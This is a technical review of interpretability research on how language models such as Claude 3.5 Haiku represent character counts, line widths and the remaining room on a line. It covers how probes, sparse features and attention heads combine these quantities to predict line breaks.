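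Correlated labels can make the angle between two quantities look smaller than it is. A character count cannot exceed its line width, so high counts come only from wide lines. Suppose a dataset has equally many lines of every width up to 150, and a model stores the count i and the width k along perpendicular unit directions, as i·u + k·v. The average width rises by half a character for each extra character of count, because the narrower lines drop out, and the average count likewise rises by half a character for each extra character of width. The average activations for each count therefore move along u + 0.5v, and those for each width move along v + 0.5u. The cosine between these directions is 0.8, which gives an angle of 37°, although the model stores the two quantities at 90°.

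The error can also run the other way. If u and v had a cosine of −0.8, the same averages would look perfectly orthogonal.

Checking the correlation between the labels is enough to detect this. One remedy is to use only counts up to 80 on lines of 100 characters or more, so that every count occurs equally often at every width. Another is to vary one quantity while holding the other fixed, which is easiest in small models trained for the purpose. No choice of text can make count, width and characters remaining all independent, because any two of them determine the third.

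Activations for the same value, such as a count of 42, can be so spread out that their average lies where few of them do. Todd and colleagues' helix in Llama 3.1 8B is a mild case, since it fits the averages much better than it fits individual tokens. The problem would be worse in a model where a growing count pushed the activation up along the width direction in source code and down in prose. The two effects would cancel in the averages, so the subspaces would look orthogonal even though the count disturbed the width reading in every document.

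Something like this happens in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where Gurnee and colleagues found three features that respond to roughly the same range of counts: one at all widths, one mostly on long lines, and one mostly near the end of the line. Researchers can detect such effects by computing the averages separately for each width or type of text and comparing the curves. They can also test the geometry on individual tokens, as Gurnee and colleagues did with the boundary between words that fit on the line and words that do not.

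A probe learns the direction that best reads a quantity, which may differ from the direction in which the quantity moves the activation. Suppose that the count i moves the activation along (1, 1, 0), the width k along (0, 1, 1), and some unrelated quantity n along (0, 1, 0). The activation is then (i, i + k + n, k). A probe for the count has to give no weight to the middle coordinate, which also depends on k and n, so it points along (1, 0, 0). For the same reason, the probe for the width points along (0, 0, 1). The two probes are perpendicular, even though the count and the width move the activation in directions 60° apart.

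Both answers are correct. The probes show that a later layer can read each number without interference from the other, while the averages show that adding to the count would also move the activation partly along the width direction. Computing the cosines both ways shows whether they disagree. For the character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku, averages, probe vectors and sparse features all have similar patterns of cosines, including the ringing.

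### The first attempt, without sparse features

The procedure assumes that researchers know which quantity to label, which Gurnee and colleagues at first did not. They began by training probes and swapping activations between prompts without looking at sparse features, partly to test whether they needed the features, but made little progress.

In hindsight, the researchers identified three mistakes. First, they did not know to separate line width from character count, so they trained probes for quantities that the model does not represent cleanly, such as a mixture of current position and line width. Second, they looked for line width at the wrong tokens because they did not expect to find it only at line breaks. Third, they started with one-dimensional regressions, which cannot reveal a curve. The third mistake alone would probably not have stopped them, because a one-dimensional probe trained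 on the right label predicts character count very accurately in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

The team then used an attribution graph, which shows how sparse features strengthen or weaken one another on the way to a single prediction. In the graph for the aluminum prompt, two features were active at the last word, "called". One responded to counts from about 35 to 55 and the other to counts from about 45 to 65. The graph also connected the previous line break to the prediction of a new one. When the researchers broke down the attention scores behind these connections, the strongest feature on the line-break side meant roughly "the previous line was 40 to 60 characters long", and the strongest on the current token's side meant "the current count is 35 to 50". So an attention head compared two separate quantities from two different positions in the text.

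However, the researchers saw dozens of features that seemed vaguely related to line breaks, and reading the passages that activated them did not make the differences clear. The differences became clear only when the researchers used the rewrapped prose, which had known counts and widths. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* describes a similar problem in open models, where automatically generated descriptions of features often missed their role in counting. Gurnee and colleagues describe one team's experience with one task, so their account can't show that probing without features always fails, but it does show that a probe may fail only because the researchers chose the wrong label.

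### Searching with less guidance

*Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (Huang and Hahn, 2025) divides the whole activation space into subspaces without labels, so it needs fewer assumptions about what to look for. The method learns a rotation of the space and splits the rotated coordinates into blocks. Training adjusts the rotation so that, within each block, every activation is as close as possible to its nearest neighbour.

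This works because a variable has only one value at a time. The activations in a block that holds one variable gather around the few points that represent its values, so neighbours are close. They spread out if the block mixes parts of two variables, because every combination of values needs its own point. The method starts with many small blocks and merges two whenever one still carries too much information about the other.

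Huang and Hahn first tested the method on a toy network that packed 40 features, in two independent groups of 20, into 12 dimensions. It recovered the two six-dimensional subspaces almost perfectly. In GPT-2 Small, they used five pieces of information that earlier studies had traced through the model, such as the identity of the previous token. They replaced one subspace at a time with its value from another input and measured how concentrated the effect was, on a scale from 0 (spread evenly across subspaces) to 1 (all in one). The average was 0.71, compared with 0.56 for subspaces built from clusters of sparse features and 0.21 for a random rotation. The 0.71 is somewhat inflated because Huang and Hahn chose the settings that did best on these same tests.

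In one layer of GPT-2 Small, separate blocks held the current token, the previous token, the position in the text and the topic. In two larger models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma-2-2B, some blocks affected only answers recalled from training, and others only answers copied from the prompt.

The position result suggests that the method could find a counting subspace nobody had thought to look for. But it could not show that this subspace is orthogonal to the others, because it rotates the space and then cuts it into blocks, which makes the blocks exactly perpendicular whatever the model does. The blocks in the language models also start at 32 dimensions or more, while the counting curves in Claude 3.5 Haiku need only a handful.

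Supervised multidimensional scaling needs labels but doesn't assume one shape in advance. *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling* (Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues, *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, 2026) starts from a list of candidate shapes, including a line, a logarithmic line, a circle, a semicircle and a set of separate clusters. Each shape determines how far apart any two values should be. On a circle of dates, for example, 31 December is next to 1 January. The method places the values at those distances and fits a linear map from the activations to the resulting points. It then applies the map to held-out activations and measures how much the distances between the mapped points differ from those the shape predicts. This error, called the stress, is 0 for a perfect fit.

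Plain PCA on individual activations can miss a shape like this if the activations vary more along other directions. Averaging the activations for each value before running PCA reduces this problem, and the supervised method addresses it by fitting the map directly to the shape.

Tiblias and colleagues applied the method to short questions about time in models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. Dates formed a circle and durations formed a logarithmic line, although the durations in the prompts were themselves spaced logarithmically. The shape also depended on the question, since with the same sentences about birthdays, asking who was oldest produced a circle at the end of the prompt, while asking who was born in spring produced clusters. Adding noise to the fitted subspace lowered accuracy in Llama 3.2 3B, while adding it to random subspaces of fewer than 100 dimensions had no detectable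 effect. The Qwen and Gemma models also formed clear shapes but answered no better than chance, so a clear shape doesn't guarantee that a model can use it.

The candidate shapes often get similar scores. For dates in Llama 3.2 3B, the stress was about 0.10 for a circle and 0.12 for a semicircle, and Tiblias and colleagues had to resample the data 500 times to rank them. When there are only two groups, such as warm and cold months, almost every shape fits equally well. If the true shape is not among the candidates, the method can only return the closest candidate.

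In one experiment on the starting dates and durations of events, the method recovered a surface with duration along one axis and date along the other. Its stress was about 0.1, compared with 0.6 for shuffled labels, so both quantities are clearly present in the same activations. Tiblias and colleagues specified the right angle between the axes in the target shape, and the linear map can straighten directions that meet at some other angle in the model, so the angle in the surface may differ from the real one. Measuring the real angle would require averaging the activations separately for each duration and each date, then comparing the two subspaces.

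## Observed activations: four quantities in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Gurnee and colleagues found curves for four quantities in Claude 3.5 Haiku: token length, character count, line width and characters remaining. Deciding whether to break the line also requires a fifth quantity, the length of the next token, which has its own curve near the end of the model. The curve for token length comes from the model's input vectors, which are part of its weights. The researchers found the other four curves by recording activations while the model read text. Both methods show what information is present, but not whether the model uses it.

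### Character count

A linear probe trained after layer 1 (the second layer, counting from 0) predicts the character count with an R² of 0.985, so the variance of its errors is 1.5% of the variance of the counts. For prose rewrapped at limits up to 150 characters, its typical error is roughly four or five characters. The 150-class logistic probes have a root mean squared error of 5 at the same layer, so the more flexible method doesn't seem more accurate. In Llama 3.1 8B, Todd and colleagues' best linear probe had an R² of only 0.86.

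The 150 average activations for the count lie along a curve, despite the good linear fit. If they lay on a straight line, one principal component would hold all their variance, but after layer 2 it takes six to hold 95%. The averages trace something like a helix in the first three components and a more complicated twist in the next three.

Such plots need some caution because PCA can produce sine-like patterns from data that change smoothly but do not oscillate, with higher frequencies in later components. *From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024), a study of networks trained on nuclear physics and modular arithmetic, calls these patterns "phantom oscillations". A helix followed by a more complicated twist fits that description, so the plots alone show little more than that nearby counts have similar vectors. The ringing is better evidence that the curve really winds, because it also appears in the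 cosines between the average activations, which involve no PCA.

In a dictionary of 10 million sparse features, Gurnee and colleagues found ten whose average activity varied smoothly and strongly with the count. For most counts, two of the ten are active, with one weakening as the next strengthens. Features for larger counts cover wider ranges, so the ten distinguish large counts less finely than small ones. When the researchers rebuilt the activations from these ten features alone, the average activations followed the original curve closely, with slight kinks near the feature directions.

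Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, call this arrangement tiling, because each feature covers one stretch of the curve. A dictionary could also represent a curve with a small, fixed group of features that are active along the whole curve and together span its subspace. Bhalla and colleagues found that dictionaries tend to mix the two, with many redundant features, some selective and others broad.

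The ten features in Claude 3.5 Haiku look tidier than that, partly because the researchers selected them for their smooth profiles. The same dictionary also contains variants that depend on the line width. However, dictionaries of three different sizes had features with very similar ranges, including the widening, so the pattern is unlikely to be an accident of one training run.

The estimate of the count improves over the first two layers. Predictions from the outputs of five attention heads in layer 0 have an R² of 0.93, which rises to 0.97 with eleven heads from layers 0 and 1.

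### Token length, line width and characters remaining

To count characters, the model needs the length of each token. Gurnee and colleagues found that the input vectors encode this length before any layer has acted. For lengths from 1 to 14, the vectors form a circle in the first two principal components, and the third component rises and falls as the length grows. Sparse features in layer 0 divide the tokens into short, medium and long, with some overlap. Some common tokens activate none of these features, and the researchers suspect that features specific to those tokens carry the length instead.

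The model represents the line width only at line breaks, where a separate family of features responds to the number of characters since the previous break. Together these features cover the range of widths, much as the other family covers the range of counts. Strictly speaking, they respond to the length of the line that just ended, which is usually a little shorter than the limit.

It is not known how the model estimates the limit from the lengths of individual lines. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that it might use the length of the longest line so far, or an average that gives recent lines more weight. In the aluminum prompt, using the longest line would give a limit of 49, leaving room for seven more characters instead of eight. The model would still decide correctly for both "aluminum" and "tin", but it would wrongly break the line before a word that needs exactly eight characters.

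Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct stores a target length in a similar place. In *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026) gave the model texts with several strings of equal length and found that it stores this length at the delimiter that closes each string.

At the current token, the model also represents the number of characters remaining in the line. Gurnee and colleagues studied this quantity only for values below 40, where two components capture 92% of the variance. They attribute the smaller subspace to the smaller range. About a third of the way through the model, boundary-detecting features respond when the end of the line is near, regardless of the next word's length.

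| Quantity | Where the model holds it | Values studied | Share of the variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token length | input vector of each token | 1 to 14 | 70% in 3 components |
| Character count | current token, early layers | 1 to 150 | 95% in 6 components |
| Line width | line breaks | up to 150 | not reported |
| Characters remaining | current token, with features about a third of the way through | below 40 | 92% in 2 components |

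The percentages are hard to compare because some may describe average activations and others probe vectors. For the character count, six components explain 95% of the variance in the average activations but only 82% in the probe vectors. Neither figure is a share of the total variance in the activations, most of which may be unrelated to counting.

The model tracks similar quantities outside this task. Another family of features encodes how much room was left when a line ended, which helps the model predict the word after the break. If the line ended with eight characters free, the next word must have needed more than eight. Gurnee and colleagues also found ringing and the baseball-seam shape in the model's representation of row and column numbers in Markdown tables.

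### Character count and line width: weak alignment

Gurnee and colleagues compared the first two quantities by training 150 probes for line width, like those for character count, and computing the cosine between every count probe and every width probe. The cosine is highest when the two values are equal, as with the probes for a count of 50 and a width of 50, but even then it is only about 0.25, an angle of about 76°.

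A cosine of 0.25 is small but far too large to be a coincidence, since two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016. The position of the peak is even stronger evidence, because it stays at equal values as the count grows, and two unrelated sets of directions would not show this pattern. The two quantities are therefore weakly aligned in the residual stream, not orthogonal or independent.

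The peak value does not determine how the two subspaces meet. Suppose each curve consists of four circles of equal weight, which takes eight dimensions. A peak of 0.25 could then arise in at least two ways:

- Each direction in one subspace makes an angle of 76° with its counterpart in the other, so all eight principal angles are 76°.
- The curves share one circle exactly, and their other circles lie in perpendicular planes. Two principal angles are then 0° and six are 90°.

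In the first case, all four circles contribute to the peak, so it could be narrow, while in the second, the shared circle would determine its width. Gurnee and colleagues do not report principal angles, so the size of any shared part is unknown.

They also do not explain why the curves align at all. One possible reason is that the model counts the characters between two line breaks and the characters within a line in similar ways, using some of the same heads. A head used for both counts would write its output through the same output-value map, so it would use some of the same directions for both numbers.

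The model has little need to keep these two quantities apart. It holds the width at an earlier line break and the count at the current token, and each token has its own vector in the residual stream. Even if the two curves were identical, a later layer reading the count at "called" would not pick up the width by mistake. The model compares the two numbers only inside attention heads, where the query-key map of a boundary head aligns the probes almost perfectly, with a small offset.

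### Characters remaining and next-token length: a flat boundary

For the second comparison, both numbers are at the same token, so the model could confuse them if they shared directions.

Gurnee and colleagues averaged activations at about 90% of the model's depth for each number of characters remaining from 1 to 15, and separately for each next-token length from 1 to 15. Where the true next token was a line break, they used the first token after it. PCA on both sets of averages together showed two gently bent curves, which the researchers describe as lying in orthogonal subspaces.

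They then added each of the 15 vectors for characters remaining to each of the 15 vectors for token length, giving 225 sums. The token is longer than the characters remaining in 105 of these pairs and fits in the other 120. When they ran PCA on the sums, a flat boundary separated the two groups.

A line should break when the next word is longer than the space left. If i is the number of characters remaining and j is the length of the next word, the condition for a break is i − j < 0. Gurnee and colleagues print it as i − j ≥ 0, which is the condition for the word to fit. With eight characters remaining, the printed version would break the line before "tin" (8 − 5 = 3) and not before "aluminum" (8 − 10 = −2). This appears to be a slip, since their descriptions of the model's features follow the correct rule. The printed version swaps the labels on the two sides of the boundary but leaves the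 boundary in the same place.

The sums are artificial points, so the researchers also used the boundary to predict whether the next token in real text should be a line break. They report an AUC of 0.91, which means that a randomly chosen token that should precede a line break has a 91% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen token that should not. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation would give 1.

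The AUC of 0.91 shows that a boundary derived from averages also works on individual tokens. It doesn't show how much the token length adds, because Gurnee and colleagues give no baseline from a simpler rule, such as one that uses only the room left. If all 225 pairs were equally common, a classifier that ignored the next token and ranked tokens only by how little room was left would already reach an AUC of 0.83. It would probably do better still if the test included tokens from the whole line, since a line break almost never comes when 60 characters remain.

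Two kinds of error lower the score. A flat boundary in three dimensions may miss part of what the model represents, and the model may predict a different word from the one that follows in the text. If "tin" comes next but the model predicts "aluminum", it may correctly compute that "aluminum" does not fit, and the test will count this as an error. The model's own decisions may therefore be better separated than 0.91 suggests.

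### Features that predict or suppress a line break

The same decision is also visible in the model's sparse features. In the attribution graph for the aluminum prompt, the feature that most influences the prediction is a late one that activates when the next word would exceed the limit. It raises the probability of a line break and lowers that of "aluminum". Its two strongest inputs are a feature that promotes "aluminum" and a boundary-detecting feature.

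This break-predicting feature is one of a family. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activity of these features for each combination of characters remaining and next-token length, and found them active only when the token was longer than the space remaining. The activity of the boundary-detecting features earlier in the model does not depend on whether the next token fits, so the model must combine the two quantities somewhere between the two sets of features.

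The model also has break-suppressing features, which lower the probability of a line break when the next token only just fits. A flat boundary explains these less easily than it explains the break-predicting features. If a layer reads the difference j − i along one direction, a single threshold can detect that the token is too long. Detecting that it barely fits takes two thresholds, for example at −3 and 0, because the feature must be inactive both below and above that range. An MLP can combine two thresholds, but the geometry alone does not show that it does so here.

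Some features in both families also lower the probability of long tokens in general. Gurnee and colleagues explain this as protection against a wrong guess, since a next token that is neither the expected one nor a line break must still be short enough to fit on the line.

Suppose eight characters remain and the model gives "aluminum" a probability of 70% and several short words the other 30%. An ideal predictor would move exactly that 70% to the line break and leave the probabilities of the short words unchanged. To test this, the researchers compared the model's predictions at the end of a line with its predictions for the same text without line breaks. The two distributions differed considerably, so the model does not seem to transfer probability in this way. A comparison based on the length of the most likely word is simpler and fits the geometry better.

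### How well the evidence supports orthogonality

Gurnee and colleagues call the two subspaces "near-orthogonal" in one place and "orthogonal" in another, but they don't report the angle between them. Their evidence is the PCA plots of averages. These plots can show that the main directions of two curves are roughly perpendicular, but the curves could still share an axis in a component that the plots leave out.

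The classifier's three dimensions also limit the claim, because two orthogonal planes need at least four. If both curves bend within that three-dimensional space, their planes cannot be orthogonal. At most, one curve's plane can be perpendicular to a nearly straight second curve. Any further bending would have to lie in components the classifier does not use.

The successful classification is not evidence for a right angle either, since a flat boundary also exists when the directions meet at 60°. *Learning from Natural Images Untangles Number Sense* shows this experimentally in image-recognition networks for two quantities, the number of dots in a picture and the proportion of dots that are white. The researchers changed the angle between the two subspaces in the activations of twelve trained networks by up to 15° in either direction, while keeping the overlap between the responses to different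 pictures nearly constant. Linear decoders, retrained after each change, read both quantities about as accurately as before.

Deleting one quantity's subspace degraded the reading of the other less when the angle between the subspaces was larger. A high AUC in Claude 3.5 Haiku is compatible with a range of angles, so the angle itself has to be measured.

The separation of the 225 sums is also weaker evidence than it looks. Adding an average for the room left to an average for the token length assumes that the two quantities do not interact, so one extra character of length moves the activation in the same way however much room is left. Gurnee and colleagues justify the sum by noting that both sets of averages are centred on the mean of the same data, which puts the sums in the right place overall but does not rule out an interaction. The break-predicting features do show an interaction, because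 they respond to a long token only if there is too little room for it.

Consider an extreme case, in which the model has already made the decision and keeps nothing else. The activation moves by a fixed vector g if the token is too long and stays where it is otherwise. If all pairs from 1 to 15 are equally common, the average for i characters remaining contains (15 − i)/15 of g, because that is the share of lengths that do not fit. The average for length j contains (j − 1)/15 of g. Their sum contains

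(14 + j − i)/15

of g. This is at least 1 when the token is too long and at most 14/15 when it fits. A flat boundary would separate the sums perfectly even though the model no longer held either number.

The real model is not like this, because both sets of averages would then lie along the single direction g, and the plots show two distinct directions. But 90% of the way through the model, some break-predicting features may already have added a little of g to both sets. This would help separate the sums and push the angle between the two curves away from 90°. Averaging the activations for each of the 225 pairs directly and comparing the results with the sums would reveal such an interaction. Repeating the analysis at layers before the break-predicting features appear would show whether the two numbers were orthogonal before the model combined them.

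Correlated labels, which can distort the angle between count and width, are probably a minor problem for the room left on a line and the length of the next word. These two have little connection, because the program that rewrapped the prose moved only the line breaks. Averaging over one should therefore not bring in much of the other, except in the middle of multi-token words. The program never splits a word, so the rest of such a word always fits on the line, and the next token tends to be short when little room is left.

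Using the true next token as a label mostly weakens the signal. The average for a length of ten includes cases where the model predicted a shorter word, so it lies closer to the overall mean than it should. If these errors are unrelated to the room left, they shrink the token-length curve without rotating it towards the other curve.

A larger gap is that tokens don't always match whole words. If a tokenizer splits a 15-character word into pieces of six and nine characters, the first piece fits when eight characters remain, but the word does not. Punctuation causes the same problem. The word "aluminum" has nine characters with its space and ten with a full stop. If nine characters remain, a comparison based on the token alone would allow the word, and the full stop would then exceed the limit.

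Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the flat boundary is only part of the explanation and that handling outputs of several tokens must involve something they could not see. Their break-predicting features offer one hint. Some tokens have no width and only mark that the next word starts with a capital letter, as in "Aluminum". The features are sometimes active at such a marker when the next word is too long for the line, so in this case the model considers more than the length of a single token.

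## Evidence from weights: attention heads that turn one curve onto another

Recorded activations show that Claude 3.5 Haiku represents the character count at the current token and the line width at earlier line breaks, but they don't show how it compares the two. Only attention heads can combine information from different tokens, and a head's weights determine how it scores one token against another, so researchers can calculate how well a count of 42 matches a width of 50 in a given head without running the model on any further text.

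### Reading a head's scoring rule

When the activations x and y in a head's score xᵀ(QᵀK)y are each a sum of pieces, the score is the sum of one term for every pairing of a piece of x with a piece of y. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) use this to explain attention in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. They write both activations as sums of sparse features and rank the pairs of features by how much each pair adds to the score.

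A ranking of this kind led Gurnee and colleagues to the pair of features behind their first boundary head, one for the current count and one for the length of the previous line. To examine the whole range of counts and widths, they then used their probes:

1. Multiply each of the 150 character-count probes by the head's query matrix Q.
2. Multiply each of the 150 line-width probes by its key matrix K.
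3. Compute the cosine between every result from step 1 and every result from step 2.
4. Do the same for a random head in the same layer, as a control.

| Where the probes are compared | Highest cosine | Best match for a count |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | about 0.25 | the equal width |
| Boundary head | about 1 | a width slightly above the count |
| Random head in the same layer | almost no structure | none |

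A cosine near 1 would be very unlikely by chance if the probes spread over many of the head's dimensions. In 128 dimensions, the highest of 22,500 random cosines would be about 0.35. But if a head mapped all the probes into a plane, some pairs would have cosines near 1 by chance. As in the residual stream, the position of the best match is stronger evidence. It stays a little above the count as the count grows.

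The calculation leaves out several things that affect attention in a running model. Cosines ignore the lengths of the queries and keys, which also affect the score. Many models use rotary position embedding, which rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on the token's position in the text. This rotation is separate from the turning of the curves, and Kamath and colleagues point out that it adds information that is not in the residual stream. A token with a high score also gets little attention if another token scores higher.

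Gurnee and colleagues also measured how strongly the boundary heads attend to the line break as the end of the line approaches. Each head's attention peaked at a different distance from the end, as expected from the weights.

Other heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku also sharply change the angles between vectors. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) studied one that responds to places. In the residual stream, a country and its own cities have an average cosine of +0.17. The head's query for the country and its keys for those cities have an average cosine of −0.47, compared with about zero for cities in other countries. The head should therefore attend to the city that does not belong. In 98% of 185 sentences that listed four cities from a country and one foreign city, the head attended most from the country's name to the foreign city.

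*HeadVis* also describes a head whose key matrix maps nearly perpendicular features close together. In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) describe the general pattern in which attention scores are high when features of the query and the key align in low-rank subspaces, small parts of the space that queries and keys share.

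### The aluminum prompt in a boundary head

In the aluminum prompt, the two earlier line breaks end lines of 49 and 47 characters. If a boundary head has an offset of six, each character count matches best with a line width six characters larger.

At "with", the second word of the third line, the count is 12. The head would respond most strongly to a line break that stands for 18 characters, but there is none, so it attends elsewhere. At "called", the count is 42 and the best match is 48. The head's response peak is several characters wide, so the line breaks for 47 and 49 both score highly, and the head splits most of its attention between them.

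The head then multiplies the vectors at those line breaks by V and O and adds the result to the residual stream at "called". This output activates the boundary-detecting features. None of these steps depends on the number 50, so the same head works at any line width.

The head does the same in the tin prompt, which has the same earlier lines and the same count at "called".

Gurnee and colleagues note that the mechanism also works for separators other than single line breaks, such as double line breaks or the vertical bars in a table, because the query-key map handles the offset while the output-value map separately copies the type of separator.

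### In what sense the head rotates a curve

The comparison depends on Q and K turning the two curves by different amounts, because the same rotation applied to both sets of probes would leave every cosine unchanged. Neither matrix is a pure rotation, since each also drops most dimensions and can stretch or shrink the rest.

The highest cosine could rise just because the head drops dimensions. In the earlier example of two curves that share one circle out of four, the cosine for equal values is 0.25. If Q and K both discard everything except the shared circle, it becomes 1 without any rotation, but the best match stays at equal values. In this head, the best match shifts to a width slightly above the count, and that shift, rather than the higher cosine, is the evidence of rotation.

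Gurnee and colleagues compare three heads in an appendix. One leaves the curves aligned at equal values, another shifts the count towards larger widths, and the third shifts it towards smaller ones. When they plotted the probes in the first three principal components of each head's query-key space, the two heads that shift the count turned the curves in opposite directions.

The researchers do not say how a shift towards smaller widths helps the model. A line cannot be longer than the limit, but it can be longer than an earlier line that ended early. A head of this type might detect that, for example when the count reaches 49 and the previous line had 47 characters.

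The reported offsets are averages over the whole range of counts, and they cannot be exactly constant because the model represents large counts more coarsely than small ones. So even in the few dimensions that the head keeps, "rotation" is a good but approximate description of how the curves move relative to each other.

### Why the model needs several boundary heads

One boundary head can detect that the end of the line is near, but it measures the distance poorly. Suppose that it puts a weight w on the line break and the rest, 1 − w, on some default token. Its output is then

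w · a + (1 − w) · b

where a and b are the vectors that V and O produce from the two tokens. As w changes, this output moves back and forth along the straight segment between b and a. If a and b stay about the same, the head can therefore report only one number, its attention weight.

That number is also ambiguous, because it rises as the end of the line approaches and falls once the best match has passed. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the head that Gurnee and colleagues label 0 gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 characters remaining. If its response is symmetric, it peaks halfway between them, at 11. The word "aluminum" would fit in 17 characters but not in 5.

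More heads with different offsets resolve the ambiguity. For example, two heads might write along perpendicular directions. Head A has a weight of 1 at 11 characters remaining, falling linearly to 0 over twelve characters on either side. Head B behaves the same way but peaks at 5 characters remaining.

| Characters remaining | Weight of head A | Weight of head B | Sum of the outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
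| 5 | 0.5 | 1 | (0.5, 1) |
| 11 | 1 | 0.5 | (1, 0.5) |
| 17 | 0.5 | 0 | (0.5, 0) |

Head A's output alone does not distinguish 5 characters from 17, but the sums of the two outputs at those counts are far apart. Although each output stays on a line, their sum follows a path that bends in a plane. From 5 to 17, each additional character moves the sum by the same distance, about 0.12.

Gurnee and colleagues found this arrangement with three heads in one layer. They projected the heads' outputs onto the two main components for characters remaining. Each output was almost one-dimensional and changed most over a different range:

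| Boundary head | Characters remaining where its output varies most |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 10, and 15 to 20 |
| 1 | 10 to 20 |
| 2 | 5 to 15 |

The sum of the three outputs was an evenly spaced, two-dimensional curve. The ranges end at 20 characters, but this matters little because few words are longer than that, so almost any word fits when more than 20 characters remain.

Similar sets of about three heads, with similar relative offsets, occur in several layers. The researchers first found one boundary head and predicted that the model would need others to give the output its curvature. Finding those other heads is stronger evidence for the geometric account than its fit to curves the researchers had already seen. Dunefsky and colleagues later found three countdown heads with overlapping ranges in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct.

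The line-breaking heads also divide the work among themselves, and each one is interpretable on its own. Luger and colleagues ruled them out for this reason, because they were looking for behaviour that makes sense only when several heads are considered together.

### How softmax suppresses false matches

The ripples in the curves also appear in the scores, so a count can partly match a width that is far too large or too small. Gurnee and colleagues write that the softmax, the step that turns scores into attention weights, makes the model robust to these false matches.

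On the five-dimensional ring of 150 values, the ripple on the far side has a cosine of 0.2. Suppose again that the head multiplies cosines by 10 and that the only other token it can attend to has a fixed score of 5. A perfect match then scores 10 and gets a weight of 0.99, while the ripple scores 2 and gets a weight of 0.05. Exponentiating the scores turns the five-to-one ratio between them into a ratio of about twenty-one to one between the weights.

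This suppression works only if another token scores higher than the ripple. Attention weights must add up to 1, so if the line break were the only token available, it would receive all the attention however poor the match. Softmax also fails to suppress a high ripple, such as the false match at the start of the line on the curve of two circles. The requirements on the curve are therefore less strict with softmax, but they still apply, and the cosines between probes are not enough to determine how well the suppression works in the model.

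### How attention heads build the count

The character count that the boundary heads use also comes mostly from attention heads. According to Gurnee and colleagues, attention heads affect it four times as much as the MLPs do.

They begin with a simple design for a single head. The line break at the start of the line gets all the attention by default, and each later token takes away a fixed share α. The output for the line break is zero, and the output for every other token is its length in characters times a fixed vector v. After tokens of lengths c₁, c₂ and so on, the head's output is

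α(c₁ + c₂ + …)v

which is proportional to the character count. But the head runs out of attention after 1/α tokens, and it stores the count on a straight line.

The heads in the first layer of Claude 3.5 Haiku use a rougher version of this design and share the work. Each one attends to the previous line break for a certain number of tokens, s, and then spreads its attention over recent tokens, up to a maximum reach of r tokens. Both numbers differ from head to head. Since a token has about four characters (the median is 4 and the mean about 4.5), the attention pattern already gives an estimate of the count:

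- If the head attends only to the line break, the line is still short, and the head writes a count of around 4s.
- If it no longer attends to the line break at all, at least s + r tokens have passed, and the head writes a count of around 4(s + r).
- If it attends partly to the line break, its output lies between the two.

The output-value map then corrects the estimate according to whether the tokens each head attends to are longer or shorter than average. Most of these heads also attend more to long tokens than to short ones.

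Gurnee and colleagues describe head 1 in layer 0 (L0H1) in detail. It attends to the line break for roughly the first four tokens, then spreads its attention over the previous four to eight tokens. While it attends to the line break, it promotes counts from 5 to 20 and suppresses counts from 30 to 80. After that, it promotes a count of about 40. Tokens of fewer than four characters shift this estimate down to between 10 and 35, and tokens of five or more characters shift it up.

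The third line of the aluminum prompt shows why the correction matters. If each word, number and comma is one token, the line has eight tokens up to "called", and at four characters per token the estimate would be 32. The true count is 42, because these tokens average 5.25 characters. If L0H1 spread its attention over the whole line, it would start from 40 and then adjust its estimate upwards, toward the true count.

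Each of these heads writes roughly along a single ray in the space of the first three principal components of the count probes. Because the rays point in different directions and the heads have different reaches, their outputs sum to a curve. The researchers took the count whose probe responded most strongly to this sum as the prediction.

The heads in layer 1 repeat the procedure, but they can also use the estimate from layer 0. Their inputs already lie on a curve, so their outputs are curved too, and together they make the estimate of the count more accurate. R² rises from 0.93 with five layer-0 heads to 0.97 with eleven heads from both layers, so the typical error falls by about a third.

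The model seems to measure line width by counting the characters between two line breaks in a similar way. Some of the heads are different, probably because the current token is now itself a line break, so the default target has to work differently. Luger and colleagues found that one of these heads attends from a line break to an earlier one and relies on character-counting heads in the previous layer.

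The same head also links the two tokens of a year, such as "1" and "776", and the pieces of long words. Its attention between the tokens of a year is strong only for years from 1000 to 1986. The researchers found this limit by trying every year, because typical examples and feature pairs had not shown it. Similarly, reading a head's weights with count and width probes shows only what the head does with counts and widths, and it may have other functions.

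### An earlier helix in GPT-2

Researchers had seen a similar curve in a simpler setting two years before the line-breaking study. GPT-2 has a learned vector for each of 1,024 positions in the text, which it adds to the token at that position. Yedidia (2023), in *GPT-2's positional embedding matrix is a helix*, applied PCA to these vectors in GPT-2 small and found that three dimensions hold about 90% of their variance. In those dimensions, the positions form a helix. Of nine versions of GPT-2, only GPT-2 XL did not show a clear helix.

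GPT-2 receives each token's position in the text as an input, whereas Claude 3.5 Haiku has to compute the character count. Still, both curves lie in a small part of the space. Yedidia confirmed a reader's guess that the token vectors lie mostly outside the helix's three dimensions, so adding position to a token hardly changes the information about the word. Gibson (2025) found that GPT-2's position vectors also keep a fairly constant length after the first 100 positions, which would help preserve them through the rescaling at each layer. Gibson argues that newer models, which no longer add such vectors, would benefit in the same way from keeping the length of any computed position stable.

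Another reader suggested that the helix might let a head find the token N places back by applying the same rotation at every position. Boundary heads do something similar with counts and widths.

However, Yedidia's next experiments showed that GPT-2 small finds the previous token differently. When Yedidia averaged the position vectors in groups of ten, the model's predictions hardly changed, and the head that attends most sharply to the previous token worked almost as before. Some early heads attend about evenly to all earlier tokens, and their outputs create a second helix that later heads can use to distinguish nearby positions.

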